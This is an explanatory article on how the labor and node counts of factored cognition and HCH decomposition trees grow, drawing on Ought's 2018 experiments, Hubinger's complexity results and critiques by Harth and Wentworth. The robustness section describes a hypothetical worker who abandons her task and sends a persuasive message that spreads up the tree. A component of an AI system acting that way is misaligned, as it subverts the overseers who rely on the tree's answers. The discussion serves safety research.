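# How the cost of factored cognition grows with task difficulty

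## How the cost of a decomposition tree is counted

Factored cognition is a method for solving a hard task by splitting it into many small pieces of work, each done by a person or language model that sees only a small part of the whole. The non-profit research group Ought made the idea its main project in 2018. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces it with a thought experiment in which you have 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question, and can hand up to 100 tasks to fast copies of yourself, each with 100 assistants of its own. You could answer many more questions this way than you could alone, but two rounds of delegation already involve 10,100 assistants. Whether such a scheme is practical for a very hard task depends on how fast that number grows as tasks get harder, which depends on what one counts.

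### Workspaces and trees

Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* uses the question "What is 351 × 5019?" as its running example. A worker has 15 minutes to answer it in a workspace, which is a page with the question at the top, room for notes, and a list of the subquestions she has asked with their answers. She asks "What is 300 × 5019?", and a second worker gets a fresh workspace with only that question in it, since neither he nor anyone he asks needs to know the original question. He might answer 1,505,700 at once, or he might first ask somebody else for 3 × 5019. The first worker could then ask for 50 × 5019 in the same way, add both answers to the remaining 5,019 and reply 1,761,669.

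The original question, its subquestions and their subquestions form a decomposition tree, with the original question as the root and one workspace at each node. The branching factor is the number of subtasks that a node creates. Depth is the number of levels below the root. If both helpers in the example ask one further question each, the tree has depth 2 and five workspaces. (With no limit on its size, a tree of humans like this has the name HCH.)

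AI safety researchers want such trees because each step is small enough for a person to supervise, whereas developers who train a system only on its final results cannot see how it reaches them. In a talk from May 2018, Ought argued that a system built from recorded human steps could produce a bad outcome only through a chain of steps that people had endorsed, but conceded that this is "far from a guarantee" of good behavior. Stuhlmüller, Reppert and Stebbing (2022), in *Factored Cognition Primer*, applied the argument to language models, replacing the human worker with a model call (one run of a model on one input). *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) also isolates the steps. The model answers each subquestion in a new context, so it has less chance to rely on stray hints in the original question without mentioning them.

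### Four measures of cost

One can count workspaces, model calls, labor hours or elapsed time. Labor hours are working time summed over all workers, and elapsed time is the time from the question to the final answer.

If a root question is split into two subquestions, and each of those is split into two more, the tree has seven workspaces. Suppose each workspace takes 15 minutes, including any time spent asking subquestions and combining their answers. The total labor is 105 minutes however the work is scheduled. If the workers take turns, the final answer also arrives after 105 minutes. If all the workspaces on the same level run in parallel, it arrives after 45 minutes, 15 for each of the three levels. If one person could do the whole job alone in 30 minutes, the overhead factor (total labor time divided by solo time) would be 3.5.

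The number of model calls can also differ from the number of workspaces. The recipe of Stuhlmüller and colleagues uses one call to write the subquestions and another to answer the question with their help, so the same tree takes ten calls, two for each of the three upper nodes and one for each of the four at the bottom. Memoization, which stores an answer and reuses it when the same subquestion recurs, lowers the count.

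If a human worker's 15 minutes keep running while her helpers work, the entire tree has to finish within that time. If her clock stops, she gains extra time to think. Ought preferred to stop the clock and have a different worker continue from the notes. This preserves the time limit, but each handover adds reading time to the total labor without adding a workspace.

*AgentR A Stateful and Recovery-Aware Software Architecture for LLM-based Auditable Workflows* (2026) gives timings for a system that scores research papers. Two shared steps together take about 28 seconds, and each paper then takes about 25. Five papers would take an estimated 154.8 seconds in sequence or 53.3 seconds in parallel, with the same seven calls either way. These estimates leave out queueing and the model provider's rate limits.

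Developers of language-model agents now build the distinction into training. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report on a model that can launch helper agents, defines "critical steps" as the main agent's steps plus, at every stage, those of the slowest helper. If the main agent takes one step to launch three helpers, which need 4, 6 and 20 steps, the total work is 31 steps and the critical count is 21. Splitting the 20-step job equally between two helpers lowers the critical count to 11 and leaves the total at 31, while splitting the 4-step job would not lower either count.

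More helpers do not reliably save more time. In *SwarmBench*, Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared ten models as managers of helper agents. Kimi-k2.5 kept the most helpers running at once, but Gemini-3-flash, with a moderate number, saved the most time. This may be partly because of re-exploration, when workers go over the same ground, and alignment, when somebody has to make their results fit together. *SquidAgent* (2026) adds both to the slowest worker's time. Both are extra work, so in practice running helpers in parallel can raise labor somewhat. It also has a drawback that is not measured in time: Stuhlmüller and colleagues point out that when all subquestions go out together, the answer to one cannot shape the next.

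*SquidAgent* ends up counting output tokens, the word fragments that a model writes, because server load, throttling and retries make clock times unreliable.

### How many nodes a tree has

A full tree with branching factor b has 1 node at the root, b on the next level, then b², and so on down to b^d at depth d. The sum is

(b^(d+1) − 1) / (b − 1)

To see why, multiply the sum by b and subtract the original: everything cancels except b^(d+1) and 1. At 15 minutes per workspace, this gives:

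| Depth | Workspaces, b = 2 | Workspaces, b = 6 | Labor hours, b = 2 | Labor hours, b = 6 | Elapsed time, fully parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 7 | 0.75 | 1.75 | 30 min |
| 2 | 7 | 43 | 1.75 | 10.75 | 45 min |
| 3 | 15 | 259 | 3.75 | 64.75 | 1 h |
| 5 | 63 | 9,331 | 15.75 | 2,333 | 1 h 30 min |
| 10 | 2,047 | 72,559,411 | 512 | 18.1 million | 2 h 45 min |

The last column is the same for both branching factors, so elapsed time alone is a poor measure of cost. Most of the labor is at the lowest level, which contains just over half of all nodes when b = 2 and about five sixths when b = 6.

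Actual trees are rarely full, so the formula is more useful as an upper bound than as an estimate. In *Planning to Hammer*, Zhang, Di and colleagues (2026) had a language model split a theorem about graphs into smaller lemmas for an automatic prover. The resulting tree had four lemmas directly under the theorem and a depth of 3, but only 12 nodes, compared with 85 for a full tree of that shape. A designer can also set a limit in advance. In Ought's scheme, the root starts with a budget of n calls, and each worker decides how much of her share to pass down with each subquestion.

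### Depth is not difficulty

Cost grows exponentially with depth for any branching factor above 1. But depth may grow much more slowly than task difficulty, so cost isn't necessarily exponential in difficulty.

Suppose the task is to read a text of n pages. Every worker who holds more than one page gives each half to a helper and merges the two replies. Workers don't have to read what they pass on, because Ought's workspaces allow pointers, which are references that a worker can forward without opening. Splitting a text of 1,024 pages into single pages takes ten halvings, so the tree has depth 10 and, from the table, 2,047 workspaces. A text twice as long needs one more level and 4,095 workspaces. In general, the tree has depth log₂ n and 2n − 1 nodes, so doubling the length of the text roughly doubles the number of workspaces.

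In some tasks, every added unit of difficulty adds a level to the tree. One example in Ought's talk is computing a conditional probability by brute force, which means listing every possible outcome, discarding those that don't fit the evidence, and rescaling the rest. With yes-or-no variables, each further variable doubles the list. If the tree branches once for every variable, ten variables take 2,047 workspaces, the same number as the 1,024-page text, and twenty take 2,097,151. Because the two trees can look the same on a single task of each kind, they can be told apart only by how they grow across tasks of increasing difficulty.

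A tree can be deep without needing many workspaces. In an example from the same talk, workers add up a list of numbers, each taking the first number and asking a helper for the sum of the rest. The branching factor is 1, so a list of n numbers needs about n workspaces at a depth of about n. Elapsed time grows with the length of the list, though, because no two additions can happen at once.

Computer scientists handle such cases with a recurrence:

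T(n) = aT(n/c) + f(n)

T(n) is the total cost of a task of size n. The worker at the top creates *a* subtasks, each of size n/c, and f(n) is the work she does to split the task and combine the answers.

| Recurrence | What happens | Total cost grows like | Doubling n multiplies it by |
|---|---|---|---|
| T(n) = 2T(n/2) + 1 | Two halves, short replies | n | 2 |
| T(n) = 2T(n/2) + n | Two halves, but each worker also reads her whole passage | n log n | a little over 2 |
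| T(n) = 6T(n/2) + 1 | Six overlapping subtasks, each half as large | n^2.58 | 6 |
| T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1 | Two subtasks, each only one unit smaller | 2^n | about 2^n |

The last row departs from the general form because its subtasks shrink by subtraction instead of division, which makes the total exponential. In the general form, the total is polynomial as long as a and c are fixed, c is above 1, and f(n) is at most polynomial. When the subtasks dominate, as in the first and third rows, the exponent is log a / log c, which can still be large. If a task splits into two subtasks that are each nine tenths its size, the exponent is about 6.6, so doubling the size of the task multiplies the total by nearly 100.

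The second row doesn't quite fit factored cognition. A worker with 15 minutes cannot read an arbitrarily long passage, so f(n) has a fixed upper limit. Any combining work that doesn't fit in that time must be delegated as further subtasks, which raises a.

The same distinction between one parameter and overall size applies in automated planning. *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems*, by Lipovetzky and Geffner, describes a search procedure whose running time is exponential in a quantity called width. Many standard test domains have a small, bounded width when the goal is a single condition, and in those cases the procedure runs in low polynomial time.

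### When splitting makes a task cheaper

Reading a book alone takes time proportional to its length, so dividing it among a tree of readers can at best keep the added work small. Dividing a search, however, can greatly reduce the total work. Someone looking for a sequence of d steps, with b options at each step, may have to try b^d sequences. (Here b and d describe the search, not a decomposition tree.) If she knows one state that the solution passes through halfway, she can run two searches of b^(d/2) sequences each. With ten options and six steps, this reduces a million sequences to 2,000. If she knows enough intermediate states to split the search into r equal pieces, the total is r × b^(d/r), which is 300 for three pieces.

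In *Resource-rational Task Decomposition to Minimize Planning Costs*, Correa, Ho and colleagues (2020) counted the squares that search programs visit on a small grid. Breadth-first search, which works outward from the start in all directions, visited 49 without a subgoal and 26 with the best one. A*, which favors squares that look closer to the goal, went from 28 to 13. The subgoal saved close to half the visits, about what one should expect on a flat grid. The number of squares within reach there grows with the square of the distance, so two searches over half the distance each cover a quarter of the area, or half in total. Cutting the count to near its square root would need a space that branches at every step.

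Decomposition also requires the right subgoal. The 2020 paper includes a map on which no subgoal helped. Correa, Ho and colleagues (2022) later found in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* that a midpoint hinders a program that wanders at random, since it would often have reached the goal without passing through the midpoint. An uneven cut also saves much less than an even one. Splitting the six-step search after the first step leaves 10 + 100,000 sequences, which is about a tenth of the original million but about 50 times the 2,000 left by a cut in the middle.

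In theorem proving, *Prover Agent* (2025) derives an exponential reduction in the number of attempts when a model proves lemmas first, with the largest reduction when the lemmas are about equally hard. The proof assumes that subgoals do not interfere with each other, but they often do. In solving a Rubik's Cube, for example, moving one piece into place often disturbs others that were already there. Someone also has to find the lemmas. Zhang and colleagues' system proved their graph theorem using the 12-node tree, after the automatic prover had failed on its own and GPT-5.2 had failed in eight attempts to write the whole proof. But a decomposition fails if the prover cannot prove one of its lemmas. With a limit of ten minutes per theorem, their system proved 55%, 52% and 16% of the theorems in three test sets, 7 to 13 percentage points more than the best competitor.

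### Stand-ins for difficulty

All of this treats n as if difficulty came in units. It doesn't, and studies use substitutes.

Solo time, the time one person needs to do a task alone, is the natural measure for human work, and the overhead factor depends on it. It varies widely from person to person. Ought's example of a question that can't be answered in 15 minutes is about spontaneously broken supersymmetry, but a specialist might well answer it in that time. Solo time is also undefined for tasks that nobody can do alone, which are the tasks for which factored cognition holds the most promise.

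Input length is easy to measure and suits reading tasks. Gao and colleagues built one set of problems from collections of more than 24 documents with an average length above 200,000 tokens. For their math problems they had to rely on difficulty ratings instead, because a competition problem can be very hard even if it is only three lines long. The amount spent on a problem is not a reliable measure of its difficulty either. Higher spending generally went with better scores on the math problems, but not reliably on the long documents.

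The number of reasoning steps is the closest match to the quantity in the recurrence, but it depends on what counts as a step. The human proof of the graph theorem has more than 25 commands, some of which involve a good deal of hidden reasoning, while GPT-5.2's planned proof would have needed about ten extra lemmas and 176 lines. The steps also can't be counted until someone has a solution. Zhang and colleagues needed an estimate before then, and running the prover on every candidate lemma would have used up their time budget, so they scored each lemma by the complexity of its definitions and of the logical statement to prove.

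## HCH and exponential growth with depth

HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH". Paul Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018) defines it using a person, Hugh, who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers exactly as Hugh would if he could use the machine too. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano, an AI alignment researcher on Ought's board, first posted the definition in 2016. He offered it as the most precise way he knew to define a human's "enlightened judgment".

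### How the recursion ends

The definition of HCH allows the consulting to go on forever. If Hugh forwards every question unchanged, so do all his copies, and nobody works on the question. Christiano concedes that HCH isn't uniquely defined in such cases, because several sets of answers would fit. One commenter on his post imagined a "universal answer" that persuades every Hugh who reads it to repeat it.

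Other commenters suggested that Hugh answer a question himself if he can, and otherwise ask only smaller questions. The recursion then ends, provided that questions can't keep getting smaller forever. But Hugh may not be able to tell which of two questions is smaller.

A call budget like Ought's always ends the recursion, and a helper returns whatever part of her share she doesn't need. The budget limits the total number of calls but doesn't determine the shape of the tree. With 1,000 calls, workers could fill a binary tree of depth 8 and have almost half the budget left, or they could form a chain of 1,000 people with one helper each.

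A depth limit and a fixed number of questions per person also determine the shape of the tree. One commenter asked Christiano what HCH could do with ten levels of people, ten questions each and one day per person. Christiano guessed that it could go from "no calculus to general relativity", at least if workers could pass pointers, and added that most people are less optimistic. That tree has 1.1 billion workspaces, so it takes 1.1 billion days of labor. If a student needs four years of 250 working days to learn the same material, the overhead factor is about 1.1 million. The commenter doubted the guess because one day isn't enough to become fluent even in calculus, and asked how people at each level would spend their day.

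### Weak and strong HCH

In weak HCH, workers exchange only ordinary text, and every question goes to a fresh copy of the human. In strong HCH, messages can also contain pointers to data or to other workers, so a worker can ask a helper a follow-up question or refer one helper to another.

This can greatly change the number of workspaces needed. Suppose a helper used a full binary tree of depth 5, or 63 workspaces, to answer a question, and the worker who asked it now wants one detail explained. In weak HCH her request goes to a new copy, who may have to repeat all 63, while in strong HCH the original helper may need only one more. Real people can't return to an earlier state of mind on request, so a different worker would have to take over, as in Ought's handovers.

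### Why n amplification steps give O(2^n) workspaces

Amplification means improving an agent by letting it, or a human, consult several copies of it. In Ought's 2018 talk, Andreas Stuhlmüller pointed out that each amplification step adds a level to the tree, so n steps give a tree of size O(2^n), which means at most a constant times 2^n for large n.

Start with one human and no helpers, so N₀ = 1. After each step, the new system is a human who can consult two copies of the previous system:

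N_n = 1 + 2N_(n−1)

The first values are 1, 3, 7 and 15. In general, N_n is 2^(n+1) − 1, the number of nodes in a full binary tree of depth n. This is less than twice 2^n, so N_n is O(2^n). The base 2 is the branching factor. With three subquestions per worker, the tree would grow as 3^n, which eventually exceeds any constant multiple of 2^n.

Twenty steps give a binary tree of depth 20 with 2,097,151 workspaces. At 15 minutes each, that is about 524,000 labor hours, or 262 years of work for one person at 2,000 hours a year. If about a million people worked on the bottom level at once, the answer could arrive in 5 hours and 15 minutes. At $30 an hour, the tree would cost about $16 million, which a large organization could pay for an important question. But ten more levels would raise the cost by a factor of 1,024, to about $16 billion, and another ten would raise it to more than $16 trillion.

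### A tree of 2^100 people

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has suggested thinking about much larger trees, with about 2^100 (roughly 10^30) people, which is the size of a binary tree of depth 99. At 15 minutes per workspace, all eight billion people alive, working around the clock, would need more than 300,000 times the age of the universe to finish it. Unlimited workers in parallel would finish it in 25 hours.

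Shah hopes that, instead of running the whole tree, developers could approximate it with 99 rounds of amplification and distillation (training one model to give in a single call the answer that a whole tree would give), or perhaps a hundred times as many because distillation is imperfect. On that view, the size of the tree describes how capable the final model might be, and the computation required depends on the number of rounds.

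He also argues that a tree this large wouldn't have to reason as a person does. Even with a billion workers, and especially with 2^100, it could rely on something closer to brute force. A person choosing among ten options at each step has to guess which sequences are worth trying. A tree of 2^100 workers could try every sequence of 30 steps, since there are only 10^30 of them. It would have too few workers to try every sequence of 31 steps, so longer problems would still need good decompositions.

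### What HCH could compute

Another way to describe the power of HCH is with complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. Evan Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) starts from generous assumptions. The human can solve every problem in P, the problems solvable in polynomial time, and nothing beyond it. The model that stands in for HCH can be arbitrarily powerful, training makes it optimal, and the human can consult it. Hubinger then asks for which classes of problems the human has a strategy that makes the optimal model's answers correct.

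In his proofs, workers imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time on a long tape. In the basic strategy for weak HCH, each worker carries out one step of the machine and sends a copy of the whole tape to the next worker. This strategy can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. The tree of workers is a single chain, but it can be exponentially long because a machine with polynomial memory can run for exponentially many steps.

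An exponentially long tape doesn't fit into a question. Hubinger's follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020), avoids the problem by having workers ask about single points on the tape. To find the machine's state at step 100, a worker asks for its state at step 99 and the symbols to the left and right of its head at that step. The workers who receive these questions ask similar ones about step 98. Even an exponentially large step number has only polynomially many digits, so every question stays short. This is enough to solve any problem in EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time.

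Strong HCH reaches R, which contains every problem that some program can always answer in a finite time. Workers again form a chain, but they pass on a pointer to the tape, so its length no longer matters. The strategies differ enormously in cost even when the machine runs for only 100 steps:

| Form of HCH | What workers pass on | Class reached | Workspaces for 100 machine steps |
|---|---|---|---|
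| Weak | The whole tape | PSPACE | About 100 |
| Weak | A step number and a position | EXP | More than 2^100 |
| Strong | A pointer to the tape | R | About 100 |

The number in the middle row is so large because every question about the machine's state leads to one question about the previous step and two about the step before that. If S(t) is the number of workspaces for step t, then S(t) is greater than S(t−1) + 2S(t−2), so it grows at least as fast as 2^t. Nearly all of this work is repetition, since only about 10,000 different questions can come up in 100 steps. Memoization would reduce the tree from more than 2^100 workspaces to at most about 10,000. Letting workers share stored answers or pointers can therefore matter far more than making each worker faster.

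The hardest problems in these classes, however, require more than polynomial total work, no matter how a tree divides it. If polynomially many workers each spent polynomial time on a problem, one computer could do all their work in polynomial time, and the problem would be in P. But computer scientists have proved that EXP contains problems outside P. For R, no single computable function even bounds the time that all its problems need. HCH can solve such problems in Hubinger's proofs only because the proofs count no work for consulting the model, however much work its answer represents.

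One commenter on Hubinger's first post concluded that nobody could build the optimal models in the proofs, and that safety arguments about such models might not apply to real ones. Developers would need guarantees that hold for suboptimal models. Another commenter objected to treating humans as polynomial-time machines. A person can solve small instances of problems that are probably outside P, but can't multiply a trillion numbers, although multiplication is in P. Complexity classes describe how the required computation grows with problem size, and a useful task may need little computation even if the hardest problems in its class are intractable. Hubinger regards the proofs as something like analogies that help compare proposals.

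Researchers have since obtained a similar result for language models. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes a model that can start a new instance of itself to work on a subproblem. Each instance has the same weights but a separate context, and can start further instances. According to *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026), a standard model whose context grows polynomially with the input can solve only problems in P, while a recursive one can reach EXP. Recursion to a fixed depth achieves no more than a single model that periodically summarizes its own notes. The additional power thus requires depth that grows with the problem, and the argument about total labor also applies to model calls.

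### Finding the decomposition

HCH may not find a good decomposition tree even if one exists. Rafael Harth, who wrote a series of essays formalizing factored cognition, separates whether a good tree exists from whether HCH can find it by imagining an oracle that gives the right subquestions at every node. HCH has no such oracle, and Harth tentatively concludes that HCH wouldn't be superintelligent without brute force.

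He compares a worker at the top of an HCH tree, who has an hour, with one person who thinks for a hundred years. Both split the problem into subquestions. But the person thinking alone can ask a question, learn from the answer, realize the question was a poor one and try another, millions of times. The worker in the tree can do this only as often as an hour allows.

In Harth's model, each answer increases a person's understanding by a fixed fraction c, so understanding grows by a factor of (1 + c)^t after t questions. If each answer doubles the worker's understanding and she has time for ten questions, she ends with 1,024 times what she started with, no matter how many people work below her. Someone thinking alone who gains a thousandth as much per question overtakes her after about 7,000 questions. If Harth is right, the worker cannot solve problems above a certain difficulty even when all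 her helpers answer perfectly, and adding levels does not help.

That conclusion seems too strong, because a worker who runs out of time can send her notes to a fresh copy to continue. The number of questions then has no fixed limit, but the tree becomes much larger. Suppose ten workers handle each question in succession and each asks two subquestions. Every question now has 20 subquestions, and a tree of depth 20 grows from 2.1 million workspaces to about 10^27. The handovers are also open to Harth's other objection, that everything one worker learns must pass through text before another can use it. A subtree may contain 1,000 hours of work, but the person who asked the question sees only the answer. She doesn't acquire the skills its workers developed, and they may leave out something that would have mattered to her.

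Ought proposes delegating the search for decompositions too. In its 2018 talk, a worker first asks "What approach should we take to problem #1?" and then asks another helper to carry out the approach. Workers can spend more on choosing an approach as the budget grows, and can also ask how best to find one. Harth replies that choosing the right subquestions may be about as hard as solving the problem, and that a good choice often depends on what earlier answers revealed. The cost of delegating this choice depends on how often workers do it. If only the root of a binary tree asks for an approach, and that question gets a subtree as large as each of the other two, the total rises by half. If every worker asks, the branching factor rises from 2 to 3, and a tree of depth 20 grows from 2.1 million workspaces to 5.2 billion.

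Shah isn't convinced that one should rule out brute force, since HCH could try many decompositions. How much this helps depends on how many each worker has to try. Suppose every decomposition splits the task in half and workers can't recognize a bad one until helpers have carried it out. With one candidate per workspace, 2^100 workspaces allow a depth of 99. With ten candidates the depth falls to 23, which is still enough for a task that would take one person 1,000 years. With 1,000 candidates the depth is only 9, enough for 128 hours of work, or a little over three weeks for one person. Brute force on this scale therefore works only if workers can generate good candidates or reject bad ones early.

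Harth gave 85% odds that Ought would not manage to demonstrate something like solving the hardest exercise in a textbook with workers who were new to the subject and had at most 30 minutes each. Shah also didn't expect a small number of people to do this without additional tricks, but he agreed that amplification might work even if nobody could ever demonstrate it this way. A failure would therefore be evidence against small trees but only weak evidence about very large ones, so the case for large trees is hard to test.

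### Wentworth's objection to splitting problems

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objects to problem factorization more generally. In what he called an uncharitable rant, he compared HCH to an infinite bureaucracy. He argued that real bureaucracies work badly even though their officials mostly mean well. He attributes this to people rarely finding clean ways to divide a problem that nobody has divided before. In his example, a product designer who knows what customers want and can also write the code does much better than a designer and an engineer working together.

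One reader who had worked on engineering teams similarly said that ten people could design a better device than any one of them, but only because they constantly explained things to each other and ended up with overlapping knowledge. The reader added that replacing them with 100 people who each had a tenth of the time would have wrecked the project.

Because the subtasks overlap, they are not much smaller than the task they came from, which makes the tree larger. If a task is 1,000 times too large for one workspace and workers can split it into halves at each level, they need ten levels of splitting and 2,047 workspaces. If both subtasks are instead nine tenths as large as the task they came from, they need 66 levels and about 1.5 × 10^20 workspaces. This growth is still polynomial, but the second tree is too large for anyone to staff.

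Wentworth also argues that alignment has many subproblems, and that a single one people can't split without missing something crucial could spoil the result. If the person at the top can't tell a real expert from an impressive fraud, she probably can't tell who could judge them either. Her helpers also can't correct a root question that doesn't express what she meant. A larger tree doesn't fix these problems, because it only adds more work on the wrong question.

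Shah replied that HCH differs from a bureaucracy because its members share a goal and are copies of each other, so they have less reason for office politics. He added that when one model fills every position, developers can work out an elaborate way of cooperating once and use it everywhere, whereas a company has to train each employee, and that 2^100 agents can use methods that no human organization can. Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, remained skeptical of HCH overall but noted that economists usually trace the inefficiency of organizations to conflicting interests, which copies of one person would largely lack.

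Wentworth answered that shared goals don't remove the need for information. Market prices, for instance, would help people decide how to use resources even if everybody wanted the same thing. He also saw no sign that a bureaucracy's problems shrink as it grows. Shah granted that the argument from size works only if each larger group of copies at least slightly outperforms the smaller one before it. He thought this was likely, partly because small real teams often do better than individuals. This assumption is central because amplification repeats the same step many times, and repeating a step that makes the system worse will not help.

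### What robustness costs

More workspaces mean more chances for error. If each worker makes a serious mistake once in a million workspaces, the binary tree of depth 20 has an 88% chance of containing at least one. Some mistakes may spread because of their content. Wentworth imagines a worker far down the tree who ignores her task and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the message is persuasive enough, each recipient passes it upward. If one worker in a billion produced such a message, a tree of 2^100 workers would contain about 10^21 of them, and the more persuasive ones would be more likely to reach the top.

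One defender of HCH responded that the tree could spend more than 99% of its effort on checking. For a system that uses distillation, he argued, this would add only a constant factor to the human labor in training. If people or models have to run the tree directly, it depends on what they repeat. The following figures are for a binary tree of depth 20:

| What happens at each question | Total workspaces |
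|---|---|
| One worker answers | 2.1 million |
| Three workers vote, sharing the same subquestions and answers | 6.3 million |
| Each subquestion goes to three separate subtrees | 4.4 × 10^15 |

Voting on the same material triples the total at any depth. Using separate subtrees raises the branching factor from 2 to 6, so the ratio of the new total to the original tree's total grows with every level, reaching about two billion at depth 20.

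Larger trees need more voters per question, however. Suppose each worker errs 1% of the time, independently of the others, and we want at most a 1% chance of a wrong majority anywhere in the tree. Eleven voters per question are enough at depth 20, and 45 at depth 99. The number of voters grows roughly in proportion to depth, or to the logarithm of the number of workspaces, which is minor compared with the growth of the tree itself.

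The calculation assumes that correct workers agree on one answer and that their mistakes are independent. The first condition fails in an example from Christiano, in which workers pick at random among 99 good answers and one bad one, and may never give any single good answer a majority. The second condition is especially doubtful in HCH, where all the workers are copies of one person. A question that misleads Hugh is likely to mislead 45 copies of Hugh, and adding more copies adds computation without making the answer more reliable.

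## Human workers splitting reading and maths problems, 2018

By July 2018, Ought had worked out in some detail how people could divide a question among isolated workspaces, but had almost no data on how much work this took. It had run only informal tests in which one person broke down a whole question in Mosaic, its web app for question trees. That person remembered at every node what she had seen at the others. Ought now planned a cheap test of how much harder decomposition gets when workers are truly isolated, using about five people and a human manager to hand out the workspaces.

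Over the rest of the year, it ran two series of experiments, each using about 50 hours of participants' time. In one, groups answered reading questions through trees in Mosaic. In the other, called Relay, programmers worked on math puzzles one after another.

### Reading questions in Mosaic

Ought (2018) held seven one-hour online sessions, about one a week, with seven to ten participants each. The participants came from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (an AI safety non-profit) and similar organizations, and according to Stuhlmüller they knew the research background. In six of the sessions they answered reading comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college admission test. All but the last session had time limits, usually 90 seconds per workspace. Participants spent part of each hour discussing strategy.

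The groups finished only a few of the questions they attempted. Ought estimated that a question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes takes "at least 1-2 hours" with factored cognition. The midpoints of these ranges are 7.5 and 90 minutes, which gives an overhead factor of 12. The factor ranges from 6, for a ten-minute question that takes an hour, to 24, for a five-minute question that takes two hours.

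One to two hours is enough for 40 to 80 workspaces at 90 seconds each. A full binary tree of depth 5 has 63. One person working alone would use only the time allotted to three to seven workspaces.

These figures are probably too low. Most of the trees never finished, so their full size is unknown, and the few that did finish were presumably for easier problems.

Ought also didn't specify whether the one to two hours are labor or elapsed time. In the second session, participants worked on five questions, and Mosaic spread them evenly across the trees, so each question had 1.4 to 2 people on average. If the estimate refers to elapsed time, the labor is larger:

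| Meaning of "1-2 hours" | Labor per question | Overhead factor | Middle of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor | 1 to 2 hours | 6 to 24 | 12 |
| Elapsed time, with five questions sharing the group | 1.4 to 4 hours | 8 to 48 | about 20 |
| Elapsed time, with the whole group on one question | 7 to 20 hours | 42 to 240 | about 100 |

The results fit labor time somewhat better than elapsed time, although Ought blamed the unfinished questions on the one-hour limit, which suggests elapsed time. If every question had needed at least an hour by the clock, a one-hour session that included discussion should have finished none of them. With five questions, a session provided 84 to 120 minutes of labor for each, minus the discussion, which is about enough to finish a few. A factor of 12 is therefore more likely, but 20 is hard to rule out.

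### Where the extra time went

Ought didn't measure how participants divided their 90 seconds. Each had to read and interpret an unfamiliar question, then either answer it or write subquestions that a stranger could understand. Somebody later had to read the replies and combine them. A person working alone does little of this, because she reads the passage once and keeps it in mind.

A short time limit can greatly increase the overhead. Suppose a worker has L seconds in a workspace and spends c of them on reading and writing that a solo worker wouldn't need. The overhead factor is L / (L − c). With L = 90, a factor of 12 means c is 82.5 seconds, which leaves 7.5 seconds for progress on the question. If c stayed the same in a 15-minute workspace, the factor would be 1.1. In practice c would probably grow, since larger subquestions come with more to read, but the 90-second limit must account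 for some of the overhead. Ought thought the "frantic action" the limit caused might make the questions harder than necessary.

Ought therefore became more optimistic about limiting characters instead of time. For example, a workspace might take in and send out at most 400 characters, or about 70 words. This keeps workers from seeing too much of the whole problem without rushing them. It also makes labor hours harder to compare, because the number of workspaces no longer determines them.

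Mosaic also had time budgets, which worked like Ought's call budgets but counted working time. A one-hour budget at the root limits the labor to one hour, so a question that needs 90 minutes goes unanswered. Participants hadn't settled whether to use up their budget or return the time they couldn't use well.

Scheduling took work that the theory had mostly left out. Ought found the human manager's job harder than expected and gave it to a program, which kept two people from working on the same workspace and made sure subquestions were finished before the questions that depended on them. This reduces waiting and duplicated effort but doesn't make the tree smaller. Neither Mosaic nor Relay had any automation, so memoization couldn't shrink the trees either.

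The remedy that reduced the size of the tree most was the oracle, a participant with full background information and no time limit. She answers subquestions that others could clearly have answered by decomposition, and leaves the doubtful ones to the ordinary workers. In a binary tree of depth 5, an oracle who answers one of the root's two subquestions replaces 31 workspaces with one, which reduces the total from 63 to 33. If she answers one of the two subquestions at every remaining node, 11 workspaces are left, six for ordinary workers and five for the oracle. At depth 10, the same rule leaves 21 workspaces out of 2,047.

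Oracles, people who could see everything and answered in place of subtrees, made it possible to test the hard parts of a decomposition within an hour. They don't reduce the work that factored cognition requires, because they do what the missing subtrees would have done. If nobody can do a task alone, there may be nobody who can replace its larger subtrees. An experiment with oracles can show that a difficult step is possible in isolation, but researchers have to estimate the work for the full tree separately.

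Overall, Ought thought factored cognition was "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It was confident that participants could learn to solve SAT questions reliably with more practice and more time per question. It also suspected that these questions hadn't yet tested the method's real difficulties.

### Relay: a chain without a tree

In Ben Goldhaber's Relay experiments, programmers worked on a puzzle in sequence rather than in a tree. Each worked for ten minutes and left, and the next continued from the notes and code. Everyone could see the original problem and all the work so far. Time was the only limit, so Relay tested whether programmers could make progress despite frequent handovers, and participants could choose whether to create subtasks.

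The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website of problems that require some mathematics and a working program. One of the easier ones is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. The website checks answers automatically, so it was clear which chains had succeeded.

In the 2018 count, 98 people signed up and spent about 47 hours making 281 attempts on 40 problems, of which they solved four. Goldhaber and Evans later gave slightly higher totals of 103 volunteers and 48 hours in *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (2020), and estimated that one of their players would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem working alone.

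The 47 hours of work covered 36 unsolved problems as well as the four solved ones. Dividing the total by four gives almost 12 hours per solution, or 8 to 35 times the solo time, but that figure includes the time spent on the unsolved problems. The average problem received only seven attempts, or 70 minutes, which may not have been enough even for one person working without interruption. Some players couldn't have solved these problems alone in any amount of time. Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that Relay with inexperienced players was "probably less efficient", and noted that they hadn't made a rigorous comparison.

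Individual chains are more informative than the total. On a problem called Prize Strings, three players in a row built on each other's work and got the correct answer. That is at most 30 minutes of labor, well within the range for one person, so the handovers added little or no work. A chain on another problem, Pandigital Step Numbers, ran to 41 players, or almost seven hours, without a solution. One line of the code contained a bug that was still there when the last player finished. To find it, a player had to understand both the problem and a long program, which was difficult in ten minutes.

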